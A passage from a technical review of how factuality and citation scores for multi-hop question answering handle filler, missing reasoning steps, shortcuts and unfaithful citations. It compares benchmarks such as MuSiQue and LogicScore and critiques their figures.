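Without CORE, GPT-2's platitudes scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can gain from repeating it. With CORE, the ordinary biographies scored highest again, though their score fell by about four points. The drop was larger for ordinary medical answers, from 83.4 to 71.3. Jiang and colleagues scored the medical answers with a method that checks claims against search results.

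Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the padding calculation. They took clean biographies, used GPT-3.5 to falsify about half of the supported claims, and appended sentences from the trained models. With enough of this filler, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the clean ones, but they never scored higher under CORE.

However, CORE would not remove the padding from the Top Gun answer. The Burbank address is specific and duplicates nothing, so it has a high weight. Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra factor that sets the weight of irrelevant sentences to zero, but a sentence can be relevant to the topic without being needed for the conclusion. CORE's rule against entailment could also remove part of a reasoning chain. A concluding sentence that names Stevens as the guitarist on the Top Gun theme entails the first hop, so CORE could not select both.

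### Giving more weight to the claims that matter

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, use GPT-4o to label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether it is true. Their vital precision score counts only the vital claims. To test the score, they had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions and then make two damaged copies of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified copy changes only "Apache" to "Sioux".

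About 3,000 of the questions had a single short answer, and a third of those came from HotpotQA. These are the average scores for that group:

| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |

The original answers averaged 22.4 claims, 4.3 of them vital, so one false claim should lower FActScore by about 4 points and vital precision by about 23. This is close to the actual falls of 6 and 24 in the last column. FActScore fell less because it also counts the 18 or so claims that weren't vital. Wanner and colleagues also calculated FActScore over the first claim, the first two, and so on. In the falsified answers, it started at around 60% and rose as more claims were included.

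Neither score fell by even one point when the key information was missing. Wanner and colleagues can detect omissions only with a separate recall measure, which compares the answer with a list of vital points drawn from source documents. It fell from 52.4 to 27.5. Their way of labeling claims may also suit multi-hop answers poorly. A claim is vital if it is critical to answering the question, and GPT-4o might mark the record label's owner as vital but not the fact that Stevens recorded for that label. The experiment damaged the most important information in each answer, so it does not show how the score treats errors at a bridge.

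### Filler in ordinary answers

Jiang and colleagues trained their models to pad, but Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found similar material in answers from models that nobody had trained to pad. They applied five published methods for improving factual accuracy to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts checkable claims and looks for evidence on the web. Filler, which they define as supported claims that are irrelevant to the request, appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies for all but one method, which had reduced the biographies to about three words.

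When an evaluator model filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of fact-seeking instructions. The Llama model without this training lost 7 points on the biographies and 13 on the instructions, so the training methods did not cause the problem. VeriScore also counted repeated claims, and in one biography it counted twice the claim that the subject was a community leader.

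One of the five methods directly rewards filler during training. The main part of its reward is *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims and *S* here is the number supported. A response with three claims, all supported, gets 0.75, and one with nine gets 0.90. Adding supported filler therefore raises the reward even when precision is already perfect. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model got 0.93 for a response that said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do.

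The filter probably exaggerates the amount of filler. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, with instructions to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the evaluator's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Amatya and colleagues therefore describe the falls in precision as an upper bound. The model is also small and dates from 2024, and a biography has no conclusion to derive, so the study does not establish how often premises in multi-hop answers are redundant.

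### Whether redundancy is a fault in reasoning

Adding a statement to a valid argument cannot make it invalid, because if *S* and *K* are enough to derive *a*, they are still enough when *S* contains one more sentence. For example, Claude 4.5's connected answer about Ulrich Walter's employer also mentioned that controllers operated the Philae spacecraft from a centre in Cologne. This detail is irrelevant, but the argument is still sound and the detail takes only a few seconds to read.

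Some evaluators deliberately tolerate extra material. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems in companies, measures completeness as the share of the reference answer's points that a response covers. The evaluator model is instructed not to penalise correct information beyond the reference. Someone researching a company may find an unrequested fact useful.

Redundancy is arguably a defect because of how it affects readers and evaluators. Someone checking the sources has to open nine documents instead of three, and may not know which three matter. Extra facts also add wrong answers to choose from. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a model had to work out the label's owner from the text of the Top Gun answer and replied "James Conkling", the founder mentioned in passing. The missing step must also have contributed to the error, since a complete chain would have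 made the right answer clear.

These effects are real, but they are failures of communication and measurement. An answer can still prove its conclusion with a redundant premise, but not with a missing step. Fixing the first defect means removing a statement and fixing the second means adding one, so a score that combines them doesn't show which fix is needed. Yan and colleagues' Essentiality score combines them, because it is the share of statements on the path to the answer and is zero when there is no complete path. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they acknowledge that it is not "a pure measure of redundancy".

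The table compares four versions of the Top Gun answer in which every citation is good. Redundant premises are counted as if any missing step had already been supplied.

| Version | Precision | Needed statements as a share of all, or 0 if broken | Missing steps | Redundant premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hops | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three hops and six irrelevant facts | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 6 |
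| Middle hop deleted | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle hop deleted, six irrelevant facts | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Only the two separate counts distinguish all four versions. They also avoid rewarding a system for leaving out necessary statements. If a system loses marks for unnecessary statements, it can improve its score by writing less, even when it cuts necessary ones. In Amatya and colleagues' study, the three-word biographies had the highest precision of any method after the relevance filter, 0.37 against 0.28 for the untrained model, but they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 in the untrained model's biographies.

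## Correct answers reached through broken chains

Citation scores overlook missing steps, and comparing the final answer with the gold answer catches a missing step only if it leads to a wrong answer. The Top Gun answer has a gap in its reasoning, but its citations scored 0.9 and its final answer, Warner Music Group, is correct. A model can reach a name by some route other than the statements it writes down.

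Skipping the earlier hops becomes more advantageous as the number of hops grows. Trivedi and colleagues, who built MuSiQue, consider a model that completes any hop correctly with probability *p* and can answer the last hop without the earlier results with probability *r*. If the hops are independent, the model completes all *k* of them with probability at most $p^k$, while going straight to the last hop succeeds with probability *r* for any *k*. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, working through every hop is barely better for three hops (0.51) and worse for four (0.41).

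The written chain can also differ from the process that produced the answer. A model can look up three facts in the right order and report only two of them, or it can guess the answer and then write a flawless argument for it. Readers rely on the written chain to check an answer, but the internal process matters more for predicting whether the model will be right next time.

### A shortcut, a memory and a guess

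A shortcut is a feature of the question or its passages that lets a model find the answer without combining the facts. Suppose the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent that year. The model is supposed to take the year from the first passage and use it to find the country in the second. If only one passage mentions a country's independence, however, the model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started. In its long answer, it might write only that India became independent in 1947, with a citation that supports it. That statement and the final answer are both correct, but the long answer omits the date the Cold War started.

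A model can answer a multi-hop question from what it learned in training, without using the passages. One MuSiQue question asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia. The intended reasoning is to identify Sam Nujoma as the first president and then look up his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. A model that has learned the list of Namibian presidents can name Pohamba directly. It might then write that he won the 2004 election and took office in 2005, citing a source for each fact, without mentioning Nujoma or stating that Pohamba's predecessor was the first president.

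A model can also guess from the type of answer the question requires. A HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. Of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question, only one is about an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name "pygmy chimpanzee". A model can copy that name without learning anything about the reserve. An evaluator model that tries to derive the final answer from the written statements, as in LogicScore's Determinateness score, could make the same guess.

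### Questions that one paragraph could answer

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested HotpotQA with a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The BERT-based model read each question's ten paragraphs separately and kept the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the gold answer. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8, on a different set of questions.

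People also scored nearly as well without one of the two necessary paragraphs. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs. Another group scored 82.1 when the researchers withheld one necessary paragraph and left the one that contained the answer.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 required more than one hop. Another 35 had weak distractors, meaning the irrelevant paragraphs contained no plausible alternative answer, as with the bonobo. In 26, part of the question was superfluous. One asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures who became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder. Eight were single-fact questions, and the other four had faulty or ambiguous gold answers.

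These categories affect a written answer differently. A single statement naming the founder of Kaiser Ventures fully answers that question, and the same is true of the eight single-fact questions. A single statement about the bonobo's former name leaves a gap, because other animals have former names and the answer does not say why this one is relevant. By this count, about half of the 69 questions that one paragraph could answer leave room for a broken chain, and the rest are easier than they look.

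Better distractors only partly solved the problem. When the researchers chose irrelevant paragraphs that were likely to mislead their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining it on similar paragraphs brought the score back to 60.1. The experiment shows that a model can answer many of the questions without combining paragraphs, but not how a model that can combine them reaches its answers. The model tested also wrote no reasoning to check.

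### A probe for disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, set out to measure how much of a model's score depends on such routes. They call reasoning disconnected if a model could assemble its answer from separate readings of incomplete evidence, none of which included all the necessary facts. For the Cold War question, their probe has three steps:

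1. Remove the passage on the Cold War, run the model, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Put that passage back, remove the one on India, and run the model again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and compare it with the gold answer.

If the result is "India", the model did not need to see both facts together. Write $S(q)$ for the model's ordinary score on question *q* and $P(q)$ for its score on the probe. The part of its average score that the probe cannot explain, over *n* questions, is

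$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\big[S(q) - \min(S(q), P(q))\big]$$

When there are more than two necessary facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups (seven ways for four facts) and keeps the best result.

XLNet, a strong language model of the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting what disconnected reasoning could achieve. A much simpler network from 2018 had about as many points left. When models also had to identify the right paragraphs, XLNet scored 14 points higher than the older network, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts. To test the probe, the researchers applied it to a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and it correctly attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning.

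The probe can misclassify a model's reasoning as disconnected if the model learned one of the facts in training. For example, when the Cold War passage is absent, a model may still recall the year 1947 and use it to choose India, which connects two facts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem would be much greater for current models, which have memorised far more of Wikipedia. The results also describe behaviour on altered inputs, and a model may work differently when it has all the passages. Neither this study nor the BERT experiment examined written chains.

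### How MuSiQue was composed to block shortcuts

The same researchers then designed MuSiQue's questions to be harder to answer this way. They joined two single-hop questions only if the answer to one appeared in the other. The Namibia question joins "Who was the first President of Namibia?" to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", which contains the answer to the first.

Their main filter hid the bridge entity, turning the second question into "Who succeeded [hidden]?" If a trained model could still find the answer among ten paragraphs, they discarded the question. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions survived. They also discarded first questions that a model could answer without any passage. For distractors, they used paragraphs that answered other questions in the pool, so that style would not distinguish them from the relevant paragraphs. They kept single-hop questions, answers and paragraphs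 from the training set out of the test set so that models could not rely on memorising them.

The table below gives answer scores out of 100. For the probe, the researchers trained a strong model on the incomplete evidence to measure how high a score disconnected reasoning could produce on each collection.

| Who or what answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
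| Model that sees the passages but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but not the passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning, from the probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People with all the passages | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

MuSiQue roughly halved these shortcuts but did not eliminate them. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the filter on finished questions, 79.0% of the second questions passed, so a model could still answer about a fifth of them without the bridge entity.

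The protection against recall has probably weakened the most. The score of 4.6 without passages came from BART, a small model from before 2021, and a current model could answer many more of the questions from memory. A second version of MuSiQue partly addresses this by pairing each question with a copy whose passages lack one of the necessary facts. A model earns credit only if it recognises which copy it can answer. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 under this scoring. A model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would also fail, because it would treat both copies alike.

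### Right answers from recent models

*MemoReason* (2026) separates memory from reading by giving nine models the same tasks in a factual and a fictitious version. Models more often got the factual version right and the fictitious one wrong than the reverse, which suggests that familiar facts help. When the document lacked the necessary evidence, models seemed somewhat more willing to answer if the facts were real, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the study gives only weak evidence that models use memory to fill gaps in the documents.

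*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) records what 19 models read before answering. Each of the 1,011 questions starts from one scientific paper. The model follows citations to other papers, reads sections of them and chooses one of four answers. *AgentHop* reports how often a model opened every paper that held part of the answer, and how often it was right when it had done so. The number of correct answers reached without opening all the necessary papers can be calculated from these figures.

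Gemini-3 Pro answered about 901 questions correctly, about 106 of them without opening every necessary paper. GPT-5.3 codex answered 834 correctly, 172 of them (about a fifth) without opening every necessary paper. When the models hadn't opened all the necessary papers, they were still right about 57% and 63% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for random guessing. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the models could also read abstracts and rule out implausible options. A record of opened papers shows what evidence a model had but not whether the model used it, and the submitted answer, a single letter, doesn't show this either.

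### Chains of thought compared with a database

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) used Freebase to check whether the steps in a model's written reasoning formed a path from the question to the answer. For a question about Justin Bieber's brother, a valid path goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and from Jeremy to his son Jaxon.

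Six models wrote their reasoning in a fixed format, one fact per step. A program matched each step to the most similar fact in Freebase and rejected the chain if any match was too weak. It then checked that each step began where the previous one ended and that the last step reached the correct answer. The test had 1,421 questions from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and 1,813 from GrailQA, all with at least two hops. The scores are F1 out of 100.

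| Model | CWQ, correct answer | CWQ, valid path | GrailQA, correct answer | GrailQA, valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

The average gap between correct answers and valid paths was 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA. Because a valid path has to end at the correct answer, ChatGPT's scores imply that roughly a quarter of its correct answers on CWQ and about four-fifths on GrailQA lacked a valid path.

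Part of the gap arises because the program rejects some sound chains. Two human experts checked 100 of ChatGPT's chains on CWQ and found that the program had recognised only 84% of the sound ones. Correcting for these misses and for the few bad chains the program accepted would shrink ChatGPT's gap on CWQ from about 13 points to about 8, if the sample's error rates hold for the whole set. The GrailQA results, where almost no chain passed, are less reliable because they had no such check. The program can also reject a true step because Freebase lacks the fact.

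Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy widens as models grow, perhaps because larger models can produce the answer without reasoning. The GrailQA results broadly fit, but on CWQ ChatGPT's gap was smaller than Qwen 7B's. The experiment doesn't test the explanation, since it compares written steps with a database and can't show how the model produced its answer. Most rejected chains contained factual errors, which a citation check might catch, so the gap is not a count of missing steps. The models tested are also several generations old.

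### When the passages lack a necessary fact

A system that searches for its evidence may have to answer without some of the facts. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured how often this happened on the 2,417 MuSiQue development questions. GPT-4.1-mini broke each question into smaller ones, and a keyword search fetched three passages at each step. Without access to the expected answer, the same model then judged whether the passages collected so far were enough to answer each hop. Its judgments matched human ones on 92% of 200 examples.

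Only 49.1% of the 6,404 hops were answerable from the passages. The share fell from 68.5% at the first hop to 43.7% at the second, 30.7% at the third and 18.5% at the fourth. The first two figures cover the same questions, since every question has at least two hops, but the third and fourth come only from longer questions, which may be harder at every hop. Later searches also depend on bridge entities that the question does not name.

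Mo and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In 30.7% of hops, the search did not find the passage that MuSiQue lists as the source. In another 27.3%, it found the passage, but the judge could not find the fact there. In the remaining 42.0%, the search found the passage and the judge found the fact in it. The overall figure of 49.1% is higher because other passages sometimes supplied the fact. In one of their examples of an absent fact, the question is where Trey Parker was born, but the passage names him as a creator of *South Park*.

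The second kind may be much rarer than 27.3%. An appendix uses a stricter count, based on whether the search found the listed passage for that particular hop, and reports only 598 cases, or about 9% of hops. They would make up about 18% of all failures, compared with the 47% the researchers emphasise. The judge was also more likely than people to reject a usable passage. Under both counts, finding the right document does not guarantee finding the right fact, but search is the main problem under the stricter one.

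The size of the collection also affects how often search fails. In *PRISM*, Nahid and Rafiei (2025) had GPT-4o select evidence from the 20 paragraphs supplied with each MuSiQue question, and it found 83.2% of the necessary ones. But when GPT-4o received only the necessary evidence, its answer exactly matched the gold answer just 38.8% of the time.

LLMs often answered correctly even when the passages lacked a needed fact. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag hops whose passages lacked the fact. Accuracy was 68.7% on questions with no flagged hop, 52.9% with one, 44.9% with two and 8.5% with four. Weighting these rates by the number of questions in each group shows that about 70% of all correct answers came on questions with at least one flagged hop. The classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time, so the 70% figure is not an estimate of how many chains were broken. But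 if even half of the flags were right, many correct answers depended on memory or a guess for at least one hop.

The study did not examine what the model wrote in those cases, so it does not show how often the answer left out the fact missing from the passages.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A system that answers from memory can still look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct and the text is the same whether the model took the fact from the document or from memory.

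A written chain can be complete even if its citations are unfaithful. If a model generates all three facts in the Top Gun chain from memory, in order, and then finds a good source for each, a reader can verify the whole argument. The citations misrepresent only where the model got its information. Conversely, a model may use every document it cites and still omit a step.

Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations in answers by Command R+, a model trained to cite sources. They took short phrases from the answers, added each one to a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

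Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, and compared the results with runs in which they planted no phrase. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. When they planted phrases in relevant but uncited passages, the model cited the altered passage instead for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

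When a passage was one the model had already cited elsewhere, the model cited the altered version somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. In the comparison runs, which left out the planted phrase, the rate was 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. A high raw rate for such passages may therefore reflect the selection.

Both tests show that a few matching words can redirect a citation. The model may still have read the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number, so the tests don't establish that the answer came from memory. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes the added text doesn't change the model's internal process, which they did not verify.

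Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the use of memory more directly by changing facts in the passages, mostly dates. If the model still gave the original date, it had answered from memory. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory still carried a citation. The rate of answering from memory also depended on how far the dates moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when a date changed by two to five years and 16.3% when it changed by more than a century.

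Entailment models could not distinguish claims that the answering models had recalled from memory from claims based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the answering models citing passages that agree with what they have already written. That explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and passage usually agree, but not this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage. A careful citation check should have detected the contradiction, so the result is partly due to weak entailment models.

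In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, included the altered date, the date it had learned in training, and a warning that the source appeared to be wrong. These answers show the reader which information came from the passage and which did not.

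## How LogicScore measures the chain, and what it found

To catch a missing step, an evaluator has to compare an answer's statements with one another. LogicScore does this by reducing the answer to simple facts and searching for a path through them. Yan and colleagues published the method in January 2026 and had revised the paper by July. Leading models get low scores, but several features of the method can lower a score even when the reasoning is sound.

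### Working backward from Warner Music Group

The method models an argument as a Horn rule, which has several conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion. For a multi-hop question, the conditions form a chain:

$$r_0(x, y) \leftarrow r_1(x, z_1) \wedge r_2(z_1, z_2) \wedge \cdots \wedge r_n(z_{n-1}, y)$$

Here *x* is an entity named in the question, *y* is the answer, each *r* is a relation, and each *z* is a bridge entity. In the Top Gun question, *x* is the theme, *y* is Warner Music Group, and the bridge entities are Steve Stevens and Warner Bros. Records.

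A language model first splits the long answer into propositions with one fact each. The printed Top Gun answer contains five:

- P1: Steve Stevens performed the guitar part of the Top Gun theme.
- P2: Stevens released *Atomic Playboys*.
- P3: Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank.
- P4: Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group.
- P5: James Conkling founded Warner Bros. Records.

The search starts from every proposition that contains the gold answer, here only P4. A language model turns P4 into a triple of subject, relation and object. One end of the triple is Warner Music Group, so the other end, Warner Bros. Records, becomes the bridge. The search then finds Warner Bros. Records in two of the remaining propositions, P3 and P5, which lead to Burbank and James Conkling. No other proposition mentions either, so the search ends without reaching the Top Gun theme.

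Write *P* for the set of all propositions and *P*<sub>path</sub> for those on the path, which is empty if the search fails. The first two scores are

$$\text{Completeness} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P_{\text{path}} \neq \emptyset\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{Essentiality} = \frac{|P_{\text{path}}|}{|P|}$$

Completeness and Essentiality are both 0 for the Top Gun answer. If the answer also stated that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records, the search could go from P4 through the new proposition to P1. Completeness would then be 1, and Essentiality would be 3/6, or 0.5. In January 2026, Yan and colleagues called Essentiality "Conciseness".

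For the third score, Determinateness, a model receives the question and the long answer but not the short answer, and has to produce a short answer of its own:

$$\text{Determinateness} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the new short answer is equivalent to the original}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reply "James Conkling" in the Top Gun example therefore scores 0.

Completeness starts from the gold answer, whereas Determinateness uses the short answer the model gave. A model that reasons validly from a false premise to a wrong answer can therefore score 1 on Determinateness and 0 on Completeness.

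### The questions and the instructions

Yan and colleagues tested 21 models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They supplied the necessary documents along with irrelevant ones, so the models did not have to search. A single chain cannot represent a comparison between two films, for example, so a language model selected the 5,721 questions whose facts form a chain. The main results come from a single run.

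The instructions for writing the answers probably affected the scores. The models were told to use "as many short sentences as possible while retaining the key information", which may lead a model to add statements that the conclusion doesn't need. They were also told to leave out anything the documents did not support. A model that followed this instruction would omit an obvious premise, such as the Grand Canal being in Venice, if no document contained it.

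The wording of the instructions can change a model's scores substantially. When Yan and colleagues replaced the ALCE benchmark's instructions with their own on MuSiQue, the Essentiality of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, rose from 23.24% to 35.25%, and its Completeness rose from 54.21% to 60.94%. The 12-point rise in Essentiality is as large as the gap between Gemini-3-Pro and Claude 4.5 on the same questions. The researchers write that their instructions consistently did better, but Gemini-3-Pro's Completeness rose by only about one point and its Determinateness fell by about the same amount.

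### Results on MuSiQue

These are results for eight of the models, in percent. The last column, which is not in the paper, is Essentiality divided by Completeness.

| Model | Completeness | Essentiality | Determinateness | Useful share of a complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.21 | 38.98 | 94.10 | 66 |
| Claude 4.5 | 63.88 | 27.13 | 89.66 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.11 | 27.27 | 87.79 | 45 |
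| GPT-4o | 57.10 | 32.54 | 93.66 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.94 | 35.25 | 95.62 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.81 | 31.78 | 85.60 | 65 |
| SelfCite 8B | 35.16 | 19.02 | 75.59 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.55 | 12.35 | 65.96 | 43 |

The search found no path in about 41% of Gemini-3-Pro's answers. The model did better on the other datasets, with Completeness of 78.65% on HotpotQA and 85.78% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

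If a model gives a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, the search has nowhere to start and Completeness is 0. The 41% therefore reflects both wrong answers and the Top Gun fault, a correct answer with a gap in the reasoning behind it. The January version of the paper does not report how many short answers were correct, so readers can't work out from the 41% how often correct answers rest on broken chains.

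Completeness and Determinateness often give different results for the same answer. Only 5.9% of Gemini-3-Pro's MuSiQue answers failed Determinateness, so at least 35% passed that test but failed Completeness. Gemini-3-Pro may have argued coherently for a wrong answer, the search may have missed a real path, or the evaluator model may have filled a gap from memory. The published averages don't show how common each explanation is.

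The instructions for the Determinateness test make it more likely that the evaluator answered from memory. Yan and colleagues describe the test as closed to outside knowledge, but the instructions they print don't restrict the evaluator to the supplied statements. In their worked example, the question is the capital of France, and the answer "Paris" comes from general knowledge, with no passage supplied. An evaluator that follows this example could answer "Warner Music Group" from general knowledge about who released Stevens's records. A high Determinateness score is therefore weak evidence that the text entails the answer.

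### What longer chains do to the score

Completeness falls as questions need more hops. These are the percentages for Gemini-3-Pro and for SelfCite, the small model trained to produce citations:

| MuSiQue questions | Gemini-3-Pro | SelfCite 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 64.71 | 40.92 |
| Three hops | 54.23 | 34.36 |
| Four hops | 48.46 | 19.42 |

Yan and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of how well different kinds of model handle deeper reasoning. But some decline would occur even if models handled every hop equally well. If a model gets each hop right independently with probability *p*, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability $p^k$. Gemini-3-Pro's two-hop result implies that *p* is about 0.80, which predicts 52% for three hops and 42% for four. SelfCite's two-hop result implies that *p* is about 0.64, which predicts 26% and 17%. Both models did better than predicted,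 so these figures do not show that a model gets worse at each step as the chain grows.

The discussion in the January version also conflicts with the paper's table. Yan and colleagues write that the Completeness of proprietary models drops by only about 10% at four hops. In the table, all seven proprietary models lose at least 14 points between two and four hops, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each lose 23.

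DeepSeek-V3.2's MuSiQue figures cannot be right as printed. Its overall Completeness is 59.50%, with 63.00% on two-hop questions, 33.41% on three-hop questions and 48.50% on four-hop questions. These figures are consistent only if at least 76% of the questions have two hops, but Gemini-3-Pro's results on the same dataset imply that at most 66% do.

### The contrast between 92.85% and 35.11%

In their abstract, Yan and colleagues contrast Gemini-3-Pro's attribution precision of 92.85% with its Essentiality of 35.11%. A low Essentiality score can come from harmless background as well as from bad reasoning, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons badly.

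Since Essentiality is 0 for every answer without a path, its average is the product of two quantities. If *N* answers include *N*<sub>c</sub> complete ones, and answer *i* has *k*<sub>i</sub> of its *n*<sub>i</sub> propositions on the path, then

$$\text{average Essentiality} = \frac{N_c}{N} \times \left(\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\ \text{complete}} \frac{k_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The first factor is average Completeness. The second is the useful share in the last column of the MuSiQue table, which is one published average divided by the other. This share is about 66% for Gemini-3-Pro and 42% for Claude 4.5. More of Claude's chains are complete, but its Essentiality is 12 points lower than Gemini's because its complete answers contain more extra material. A developer who saw only the Essentiality scores might try to fix Claude's reasoning when its answers mainly needed trimming.

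The balance between missing paths and extra statements also varies by dataset. On MuSiQue, Gemini-3-Pro fell 61 points short of a perfect Essentiality score, losing 41 points to answers with no path and 20 to extra statements in complete answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it fell 46 points short and lost only 14 of those points to answers with no path.

The 35.11% figure appears in none of the paper's tables. Gemini-3-Pro's Essentiality was 39.69% on HotpotQA, 38.98% on MuSiQue and 53.93% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which average 44.20%. The closest match is 35.06%, the simple average of its MuSiQue scores for two, three and four hops. The January version also has no table of attribution precision, so readers cannot check whether the precision figure and the 35.11% describe the same questions, or whether models with better citations tend to have better or worse chains.

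Separating the two factors also clarifies a claim about model size. In the January version, Yan and colleagues describe a "scaling paradox" in which larger Qwen3 models become more consistent but less concise. On HotpotQA, Essentiality fell from 52.01% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 45.62% for the 235-billion-parameter one. They write that MuSiQue shows the same trend, but Essentiality rose there, from 31.78% to 35.25%. The useful share of complete answers did fall on all three collections, from 71% to 62% on HotpotQA, 65% to 58% on MuSiQue and 67% to 62% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Essentiality still rose on MuSiQue because the larger model completed more chains, which outweighed the fall in the useful share.

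Even so, there is little evidence that size has a general effect. Starting the comparison at the 14-billion-parameter model makes the effect look larger, because the 8-billion-parameter model's useful shares were 63%, 60% and 65%, only slightly higher than those of the largest model. The useful share also covers different questions for each model, and a weak model may complete mainly the easy chains, which leave less room for digression.

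### Three answers about Ulrich Walter's employer

The question about the headquarters of Ulrich Walter's employer is the paper's clearest example of citation scores ranking answers in the wrong order. Yan and colleagues show three models' answers, each with a citation F1 score and a FActScore.

| Model | Their label | Citation F1 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Broken | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | Connected | 0.85 | 0.88 |
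| Gemini-3-Pro | Deviated | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Only Claude identified the German Aerospace Center (DLR) as Walter's employer and placed its headquarters in Cologne. Gemini-3-Pro instead described Walter's research posts at Argonne National Laboratory and at Berkeley. FActScore gave the broken answer and the irrelevant one full marks and ranked Claude's, the only connected answer, last. Claude's answer scored only 33.3% on Essentiality because most of its statements were not part of the reasoning path.

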